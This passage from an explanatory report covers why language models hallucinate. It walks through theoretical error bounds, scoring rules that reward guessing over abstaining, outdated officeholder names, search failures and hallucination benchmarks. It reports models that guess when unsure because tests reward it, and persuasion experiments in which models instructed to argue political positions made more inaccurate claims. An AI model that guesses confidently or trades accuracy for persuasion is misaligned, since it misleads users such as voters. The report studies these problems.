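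Sorting mistakes translate into writing mistakes. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. If the model wrongly labels it valid, the model must be giving it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will write it at least twice as often as it occurs in the pile. The opposite mistake is to label a true statement an error because its probability is too low. If the model gives too little probability to true statements, the remainder has to go somewhere, and most of it goes to false ones. Together, these two cases give

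err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of false statements the model writes. For example, if the model mislabels 10% of the pile, there are 100 possible errors for every valid statement, and δ is 0.02, then at least 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02, or 17%, of what it writes will be false.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining should make δ small. If it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would already have made that change.

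The result therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't rule out such a program because it is badly calibrated as a model of human text.

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. The model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new by the share of observations seen only once so far. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all, and the model can only guess at those. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability,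 is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With sr at 20%, δ at zero and 100 million examples, the bound is 18%. With one million examples it drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 it falls below zero, which makes it useless. So 20% is a good approximation of the bound only for very large collections of facts.

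The theorem fits ministers' names less well than birthdays. With only 20 plausible wrong names, the second term alone is 0.1, and even with 100 million examples the bound falls to about 8.5%. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, but a minister's name is partly predictable from the country and the governing party.

The share of facts seen once, sr, is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose ten examples mention ministers: eight name the prime minister, one names the fisheries minister and one names the sports minister. Two of the three ministers appear only once, but sr is 2/10, or 20%. The error rate is weighted the same way, so it describes users who ask mostly about the prime minister. It could be far higher for someone who asks only about junior ministers.

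Kalai and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't explain the invented references for which models have been notorious. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, so few should count as seen once. The team suggests that neural networks store such facts less reliably than databases do. Overshadowing could be part of the reason, since it can suppress a fact that appeared many times if a rival appeared more often.

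In a talk, Santosh Vempala described his work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns have since tested it empirically. Kalai and colleagues cite their study, published in 2026, and say that it largely corroborates the link between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework that this work grew out of has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training documents, much like Bang and colleagues' definition. The newer theorem separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text has no errors. Political text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher in that case, though the theorem doesn't quantify the increase.

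### The grading argument

Post-training is supposed to remove the guesses that pretraining leaves behind. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests reward models for continuing to guess.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% confident that the fisheries minister is Reit, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is better, as it is at any confidence above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, the same guess scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and abstaining is better. In general, with confidence p and a penalty of L points, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

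| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to make a guess worthwhile | Value of a guess at 30% confidence | Value of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gave the penalty for a 75% threshold as two points, but its formula gives three, which the 2026 version uses.

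"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale and may rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy distorts the comparison because it puts o4-mini first, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

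The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that grading makes hallucination persist. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose data, methods and models, so the scoring rule shapes the product. That is plausible, but they scored finished models in their experiments and didn't train any under different rules. Accuracy scores may push developers toward models that guess, but developers evidently don't have to follow them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, and the company already ranks no answer above a wrong one in its published guidelines for model behavior.

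The right penalty for a wrong answer is also unclear. Naming the wrong minister in a pub quiz does little harm, but naming the wrong candidate in a voter guide could make someone lose their vote. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They concede that real users rarely specify how confident they want an answer to be, and that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use.

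Telling a model the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem by itself. In February 2026 the team told four leading models how it would score them. The models abstained more as the penalties rose, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

### What abstention costs in correct answers

Tests on the same four models show what is lost when a system abstains more. The team had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This check requires no extra training. The percentages below are shares of all 4,326 questions, without a stated scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the team's published scores, which subtract wrong answers from correct ones.

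| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Wrong answers avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | About 2 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | About 4 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | About 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | About 3 |

For every model, the check prevented more wrong answers than it removed correct ones. It still lowers accuracy scores, because every model lost correct answers. The tradeoff was least favorable for Gemini 3 Pro, but even there the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

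Kalai and colleagues also report that the check raised scores when they stated a penalty of zero. In that condition, they replaced the usual check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so the result is not evidence about abstention.

The effect of training is harder to isolate. GPT-5-mini abstains far more than the older o4-mini, but the two differ in many other ways. The size of the gap also varies between runs. Kalai and colleagues earlier reported that the newer model, which they called gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

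A cleaner comparison uses GPT-5-mini alone. When Kalai and colleagues told it that abstaining would earn nothing and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct, which suggests that the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly.

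Other developers also report gains from training, though with less detail about the drawbacks. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Google's technical report on Gemma 2 says that including examples that encourage refusals improved the model's factuality scores. Teaching a model the missing facts is not a simple alternative. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others in which further training on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

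## Why former officeholders persist, and what web search changes

Suppose that in September 2026 a chatbot without web search names Tomas Hale as the health minister of our fictional country. Ines Varga replaced him in November 2025. If the model's training cutoff was September 2025, its training text contained no report of the change, so it had little chance of naming Varga. If the cutoff was June 2026, its training text probably contained many sentences about Varga, but the model still gave Hale a higher probability. The user sees the same wrong name in both cases, but correcting the first error requires newer text, while a better question may be enough to correct the second.

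### Changes after the cutoff

Some developers have shortened the gap between a model's cutoff and its release. Anthropic publishes many of its system prompts, the instructions it places before each conversation with its chatbot Claude, and these give each model's "reliable" cutoff. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) gives a cutoff of the end of May 2025 in the February prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, and the end of January 2026 in the April prompt for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, gives the end of June. The gap at release therefore fell from eight months to two. A model's information continues to age after release, so after a year in service it also lacks that year's elections and reshuffles.

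A cutoff date can also make a model's knowledge seem more current than it is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model family. The data ran to 2023, but the most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. They also found that the smaller of two OLMo 2 models was best at predicting the versions of Wikipedia articles from October 2018, five years before the cutoff. A minister who took office just before a cutoff may therefore appear in far less of the text than their predecessor, and the model may name the predecessor instead.

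### Models that have both names

Researchers have tested models for outdated answers since at least 2021, when SituatedQA asked questions whose answers depend on time or place. PAT-Questions (2024) asked about the present and updated its answer key automatically as facts changed. Tests like these count a wrong name as an error, but they don't show whether the model had also learned the right one.

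Adding a date to the question can help to find out. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Training cutoff | Question | Hale | Varga | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "Who is the health minister?" | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| September 2025 | "In May 2026, who was the health minister?" | 58% | 2% | 40% |
| June 2026 | "Who is the health minister?" | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| June 2026 | "In May 2026, who was the health minister?" | 20% | 60% | 20% |

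The model with the earlier cutoff favors Hale whether or not the question includes a date, because its training data didn't link Varga to the post. The model with the later cutoff switches to Varga when the question includes a date, so its weights must already have linked her to the office.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this situation parametric temporal conflict. For an old name and a new one, it requires

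P(old | question) > P(new | question), and

P(new | question with date) > P(old | question with date).

The team looked for such conflicts in 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata, all in posts that one person holds at a time. Of these, 183 were between heads of state, 3,583 between heads of government, 208 between chief executives, 2,381 between chairpersons and 2,391 between head coaches. The heads of government include local ones, such as the mayor of Rio de Janeiro.

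A handover qualified if the old holder had served at least 180 days, the new one started within 60 days of the old one's departure, and the two were different people with English names in Wikidata. The French presidency's passage from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012 qualified, but Stephen Harper's reappointment as Canadian prime minister did not. Software applied these rules. The researchers selected 200 records to check by hand but had not finished checking them, so the number of remaining errors is unknown.

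They tested four open base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. In the main test, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two names rather than having the models write answers. They averaged the log probabilities over each name's tokens so that longer names were not at a disadvantage. They counted the new name as recoverable if its average was at least −3, a typical probability of about 5% per token, when the question included a date.

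| Model | Old name ahead (all records) | New name recoverable (all records) | Conflict (recoverable records) | New name ahead after adding a date (conflict cases) | New name ahead after asking for an up-to-date answer (conflict cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
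| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The column for adding a date overstates the benefit, because Hossain and colleagues had already used a dated question, "As of [date], who was…", to identify the conflict cases before testing a similar one that began "In [date]:". The result mostly shows that the two ways of giving a date work about equally well. Across all the records, adding a date put the new name ahead in only about 5% to 14% of the cases where the old name had been leading, depending on the model. It also changed some answers from the new name to the old one. Llama favored the new name in 46.0% of all records without a date and in 50.5% with one.

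Temporal conflict therefore occurs, but it explains only a minority of the outdated preferences in these models. In many of the other cases, the model may not have learned either name. That would fit the first column, where the old name is favored only slightly more often than chance.

### Which posts and years cause conflicts

Conflicts were most common for heads of state. They occurred in 6.6% to 23.5% of those handovers, depending on the model, which is two to three times the rate for the next kind of post. But there were only 183 such handovers, so Llama's 23.5% amounts to 43 cases. Presidents and monarchs are also famous, so a model is more likely to know both names, and a conflict can occur only when it does.

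The results don't show that politics is especially prone to the problem. Hossain and colleagues write that politics had the highest rate in every model, but in their figures sports had a higher rate than politics in both Mistral (6.6% against 6.1%) and Llama (7.6% against 7.2%). Llama's rate for heads of government, calculated from the published rates, is about 6.4%, well below its rate for heads of state.

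In the three larger models, the rate peaked for handovers in 2020 and 2021. One explanation is that earlier successors had time to build up coverage, while the most recent ones hardly appeared in the training text. Llama, which has a later cutoff, still had a substantial rate for 2022 to 2024.

The four models had 1,287 conflict cases between them, but only six were common to all four, so a developer can't rely on another model's list of problem offices. Hossain and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognize conflicts from a model's internal activity, but it performed at or slightly above chance.

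Hossain and colleagues suggest that the old name has an advantage because it appears in more training text. This would be a case of the overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues measured, with the former minister's name as the better-known one. But Hossain and colleagues did not count mentions of the names, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Whether the new name comes out

The researchers also ran a dated question, copied the model's internal activity at the last token in one layer, and inserted it into a run of the undated question. At each model's best layer, this put the new name ahead in 72% to 85% of conflict cases. These layers were all late in the network, and Llama's was the last. Activity that late nearly determines the next token, so copying it is close to copying the answer.

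A better test measured the average change in the model's internal activity when a question included a date, then added that change to the activity for undated questions. This put the new name ahead in 62% of conflict cases in the larger Qwen model, compared with 18% for a random change of the same size. In Mistral, the figures were 29% and 24%. This is good evidence that the preference corresponds to an identifiable direction in Qwen's internal activity, but weak evidence for Mistral.

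A model that puts the new name ahead of the old one may still not write it. When Hossain and colleagues let the models answer freely on 32 to 87 conflict cases each, adding a date produced the new name only 1% to 15% of the time. This was better than the plain question in two models and worse in the other two. Base models often continue a question without answering it, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President."

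The test for recoverable names is also lenient, since a four-token name can pass with a total probability of about six in a million. Hossain and colleagues have shown that some models contain a usable association with the new officeholder, but a chatbot could need much more than a date to name that person.

### What "current" refers to

For conflict cases, telling the model to give the current, most up-to-date fact worked much less well than giving it a date, probably because what "current" refers to depends on the date. Training text may include both "the current health minister, Tomas Hale" and "the current health minister, Ines Varga", each true when written. A model without tools can't look up the date, so if the prompt doesn't give one, the answer depends on a default the model learned in training.

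Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this default in two ways. They asked the model for the current year, and they gave it phrases such as "In 2021 there" to see whether it was more likely to continue with a past verb, such as "was", or with "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the present and future verbs are more likely is the current year implied by the model's grammar. Across 13 base models, this implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of ten months.

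Asking base models directly for the year gave less consistent results. The two OLMo 2 models' answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and training stage. After post-training on conversations in which 2023 was the most common year, both consistently answered 2023.

The researchers then tried to get the models to treat a different year as the present. They trained a version of the smaller OLMo 2 model with a system prompt giving the year, and tested it on 351 years, from 1900 to 2250. It named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, always named the right year, but its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested.

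A chatbot that correctly gives the year as 2026 may therefore still write about politics as though it were 2024. This is an inference, because the experiment did not combine a stated year with questions about officeholders. The experiment also counted a tense shift as a failure if it came even one year too early or too late.

A separate test asked for the latest holder or winner of 18 recurring titles, including the US presidency and five other political offices. The OLMo 2 base models gave the current answer, as of 2023, in 4% of 108 responses, an older one in 81%, and other kinds of hallucination in 15%. After post-training, 25% of responses were current, about 16% were out of date and 5% were other hallucinations. In the other 54%, the models declined to answer, which accounts for much of the drop in errors. These are small models, and their error rates are weak evidence about the leading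 chatbots of late 2026.

### How a search can still end with the wrong name

Web search could solve both problems, because recent pages about the health ministry name Varga. But the system has to decide to search, choose suitable pages, work out how old they are, and write an answer that matches them. If each step succeeded 95% of the time and every failure produced a wrong name, about 81% of answers would be right.

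**Deciding to search.** A model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it needs to search. All the text about the current minister from before the cutoff may have named Hale, so the model can be very confident in an answer that is now out of date. Whether to search should depend on the kind of question, and the model should search when asked about officeholders even if the answer seems obvious.

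Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, given more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. That leaves at least 48 and 30 prompts, respectively, without a search. Anthropic's three example prompts all mention 2026, an obvious sign that the user wants recent information, but a question like "Who is the fisheries minister?" contains no such clue. The test measured only whether the models searched, and a search can still lead to a wrong answer.

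Outsiders can't easily check the rules behind these decisions. For current models, Anthropic publishes only a version of the system prompt used in some chats with web search turned off, according to its *System prompts* page.

An official page is usually the safest source for a voting rule or an officeholder, but a system with web search may choose another page. Before the midterms, States United, a US democracy organization, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions. Its *AI and Elections* reports that the tools connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time.

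Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors in the Washington Post's test to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. The small Georgia site that led ChatGPT to give a wrong answer about a congressional district was one of them. Another, the Ballot Brief, was among the sites chatbots cited most. A former executive of the video platform Rumble runs it and produces much of its content with AI tools. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, told the Post that it draws on official government sources.

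AI-written pages can be accurate, but they make errors harder to catch. If one model puts a county in the wrong district and a website publishes the error, a second model can cite that page as evidence. A user who checks the second model's answer against the website will find that they agree, because both contain the same error.

A web search might return an article from 2024 that begins, "Health minister Tomas Hale said on Tuesday…". The sentence was accurate when it appeared, but it is only useful if the system also finds the publication date and compares it with today's. A date at the top of the page may not help, since it can be the date of a small correction to a much older article.

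Several of the recorded substitutions look like failures of this kind, such as Copilot's answers from old BBC and CBC pages and the 2024 election dates that de la Fuente and colleagues received from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The audits recorded answers and links but not the steps in between, so an old source doesn't prove the system misread the date. The search may have found nothing newer, or the model may have had the date but not used it.

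A model can still give the wrong name after retrieving a correct, recent page, because the probability of each name depends on both the retrieved text and the associations the model learned in training. An article about Varga might raise her probability from 30% to 80% and leave Hale's at 15%. Software that samples from those probabilities would still name Hale in about one answer in seven.

ChatGPT named Francis as pope, and Gemini treated Donald Trump's second term as hypothetical, while citing pages with the correct information. Hossain and colleagues' results make it plausible that an old association outweighed the page in these cases. But a system can also cite a page after reading only an extract, and the extract may not have included the correct information.

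### Giving the model the date

The easiest remedy is to tell the model today's date. Claude's apps have done this through the system prompt. Anthropic says its updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, so a newsroom that builds its own tool on Claude has to supply the date itself.

The evidence for adding a date to the prompt is mixed. In Hossain and colleagues' conflict cases, a date usually put the new name ahead of the old one, and 93% to 98% of answers to control questions stayed the same. However, it had little effect across the whole benchmark and no consistent effect when the models wrote freely. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year worked better after training with such prompts. Without that training, the smaller OLMo 2 model named the stated year only 50.7% of the time.

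A date in the prompt can show that time has passed since the model's cutoff, but it can't supply a name the model never learned. Anthropic uses the date this way in its prompts, which instruct Claude to give the most recent officeholder from its training, warn that the answer may be out of date, and suggest a web search. The warning helps a user who reads it, even if the name is wrong. Anthropic has not published figures on how often Claude follows these instructions.

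### Adding recent changes to the system prompt

A company can also put the new officeholder's name in the prompt. The February 2026 prompt for Opus 4.6 included the statement that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the model would otherwise produce denials that Trump was president. Willison attributes this to the model's training cutoff combined with training data about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election.

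The cutoff alone can't explain the added line, because it fell four months after the inauguration. The line looks more like a remedy for temporal conflict than for missing knowledge. Willison also links its removal from the Opus 4.7 prompt to that model's later cutoff. But Anthropic had already left it out of the prompt for Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff was only about two months later than Opus 4.6's.

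Anthropic has used the same method for at least one event after a cutoff. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the Claude Opus 5 prompt about US export controls that led the company to suspend access to two of its models in June 2026. The notice instructs Claude to confirm the events if asked and to check for newer information when it can search.

Willison's account suggests that such statements work, but it is not a controlled comparison of answers with and without them. The method also doesn't scale well. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark contains about 250 political handovers a year, even after their strict rules excluded many others. A company can list new presidents, but few would list every deputy minister, whom a model is least likely to know. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, since an old entry would produce a superseded answer.

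### Official data and disabled features

Anthropic and OpenAI have both partnered with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organization that provides voting information. In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude would show a banner directing users to the organization's TurboVote service when they asked about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. By October, according to Schaul and Duncan, Anthropic had announced a further arrangement to bring official state voting information directly into conversations.

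A banner directs users to a better source but leaves the chatbot's answer unchanged, while data supplied to the model can correct the answer. The Post found that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors, but it did not establish whether the chatbots had used the partner's data in their wrong answers. A fair test would compare answers to the same questions with and without the data. Even if the partnership works well for ballots, it won't help a user in another country find out who the justice minister is.

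Licensing deals with news publishers raise the same question. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) argues that the deals have not produced accurate retrieval, citing a poor result for ChatGPT on a collection that included licensed articles. A license therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, though the result leaves open whether ChatGPT did better on the licensed articles than on the rest.

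Amazon's pause of Alexa's voter guides stops new errors in that feature, but it also removes the correct guides, and people may turn to a less reliable source. A narrower option is to withhold only the details the system can't confirm. In the Post's test, ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong congressional districts, mainly because they usually didn't name a district.

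## How often models state false facts, by answer and by claim

A language model's measured hallucination rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search the web, how the tester scores abstentions, and whether the tester counts whole answers or separate claims. Even a developer's own figure can change within hours. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, early versions of its announcement gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By late afternoon, according to Fortune (2026), the rates were 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of performance. The revision lowered Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

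### From claims to whole answers

A claim-level error rate is the share of individual factual claims that are false. A response-level error rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one error. Suppose a chatbot writes profiles of ministers such as Ines Varga, each with 30 factual claims, and 2% of its claims are false. If the errors are independent, each claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the chance of at least one error in a profile is

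1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

Only 2% of the claims are false, but about 45% of the profiles contain at least one false claim. At the same error rate per claim, 18% of answers with ten claims and 87% of answers with a hundred would contain one.

Errors in real text are not independent, because one mistake often leads to another. When Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong congressional district, it then described the wrong district's race. Errors also cluster by subject. A model may have learned far more about a prime minister's career than a deputy minister's, so most of the false claims end up in the deputy's profile.

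For a given rate of false claims, fewer answers contain an error when the false claims cluster in the same answers. If 2% of claims are false, a profile of 30 claims contains 0.6 false claims on average. The share of profiles with an error could then range from 2%, if those profiles were entirely false, to 60%, if no profile had more than one false claim. If false claims always came in threes, the share would be at most 20%. A claim-level rate therefore can't be converted into a response-level rate without knowing how the errors cluster.

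The reported error rate also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose one conversation contains 20 claims, eight of them false, and another contains five claims, all true. Pooling all 25 claims gives an error rate of 32%, while averaging the two conversations' error rates, 40% and 0%, gives 20%.

### Tests with short answers

Short questions avoid most of these problems, because each answer contains one claim. In SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 questions that Kalai and colleagues used, a grading model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's paper on the test, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), acknowledges that the results don't show whether a model that is more accurate in short answers is also more accurate in long text.

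The questions are also unusually hard. OpenAI designed the test to challenge leading models, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% when it came out. A model that gets 30% of these questions wrong should get a smaller share of ordinary questions wrong.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, which had some incorrect reference answers and an unbalanced mix of questions. When a reference answer is wrong, a correct response is scored as a hallucination. These scoring mistakes can make up a growing share of recorded errors as models improve.

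These tests leave out questions about who holds an office now. According to Bang and colleagues, SimpleQA's criteria include that the answer must not change over time and that the question must have been answerable as of 2023. The closed-book part of another benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), has a similar rule, allowing permanent facts and questions that state a date, such as who was US president in 1995. This keeps the answer key valid for years, but a model could get a perfect score and still name a former president as the current one.

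FACTS also has a separate part in which models can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% without search and 83.8% with it, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two parts use different questions, so the gaps don't measure the effect of search precisely, but Claude's gap of more than 40 points suggests that search matters a great deal.

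An accuracy score doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so Hacks/Hackers is mistaken to infer from Gemini's overall score of 68.8% that the model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, so its low closed-book score on FACTS may also be partly due to abstentions.

### More knowledge without fewer guesses

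*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that tests a model's recall of facts separately from its behavior when it can't recall them. Software generated 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if confident.

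A grading model then classes each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers in these four classes, the benchmark's three measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), and

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it answers partially or not at all. A model with a rate of 80% may therefore be wrong on 8% of all questions or on 60%, depending on how many it answers correctly.

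The table applies these formulas to Artificial Analysis's published scores. It gives accuracy for every model except Gemini 4 Carbon, along with either the net score or the hallucination rate. The other figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

| Model and date of score | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
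| Claude Haiku 4.5, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

In the spring scores from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. It gave fewer wrong answers overall because there were fewer questions it couldn't answer. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time, at least as often as GPT-5, so a user who asked about something outside its knowledge was no less likely to get a false answer.

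Google's models changed in the opposite way. In the March scores from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro but gave about half as many wrong answers.

The two most recent rows come from Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised test that drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so these rows are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but answered roughly 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but only about 5% wrongly, which gave it the best net score.

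Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in November, at 4%. Since it was not among the top three by net score, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't answer many questions and must have abstained or given partial answers on nearly everything it didn't know.

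The net score has a similar weakness, because a program that never answered would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

These figures describe specialist questions answered from memory, so Carbon's 5% is not the rate at which it names the wrong minister. The original set also contained little recent material, with fewer than 2% of its questions depending on information first published in 2025.

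### Splitting long text into claims

Long answers, such as biographies, need a different method because they can't be marked simply right or wrong. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to divide a text into short statements that each contain one fact, then calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses web search instead. A model rewrites each statement to make sense on its own, drops any that are irrelevant to the question, searches for evidence on the rest, and labels each one as supported or not.

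Both methods check whether sources support a claim, so a true claim about an obscure official can fail because the sources searched don't cover it. The share of supported claims also favors short answers, since a profile with only one claim scores 100% if that claim is supported. SAFE's developers therefore combine that share with a measure of how many supported facts the answer contains.

The result also depends on how the software divides a sentence. Take the earlier false sentence, "On 4 March 2026 the health minister, Tomas Hale, presented the hospital bill to parliament." Only the name is wrong. One program might extract these three claims:

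- Tomas Hale was the health minister on 4 March 2026.
- Tomas Hale presented the hospital bill to parliament.
- Parliament received the hospital bill on 4 March 2026.

Two of the three claims are false, an error rate of 67%. Another program might replace the second claim with "The health minister presented the hospital bill to parliament", which is true, so the same substitution would produce an error rate of 33%. If that program also dropped the date from the first claim and wrote "Tomas Hale was the health minister", that claim would be true too, leaving no false claims.

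### Claims in political conversations

The largest count of claims in political text comes from a study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, chatbots tried to change participants' views on 707 political issues. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and used 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, all three of which their developers have since replaced.

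Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after discussing it with a chatbot for two to ten turns. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the position, often with a particular strategy such as storytelling, appealing to moral values or presenting facts. A control group had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

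The average score was 77. The checker gave 19% of the claims a score of 50 or less, which Hackenburg and colleagues count as inaccurate. This rate is per claim and comes from models instructed to persuade, so it doesn't show how often the same models would be wrong when answering neutral questions.

More persuasive conversations tended to be less accurate. The most effective strategy was telling the model to present facts and evidence, which moved opinions 27% further than simply telling it to be persuasive. Under this strategy, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

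GPT-4o's error rate less than doubled when it was instructed to use facts, but a participant saw at least four times as many false claims. The model made more than 25 claims per conversation with those instructions and fewer than ten without them. At the accuracy rates above, that comes to more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation with the instructions and about two at most without them.

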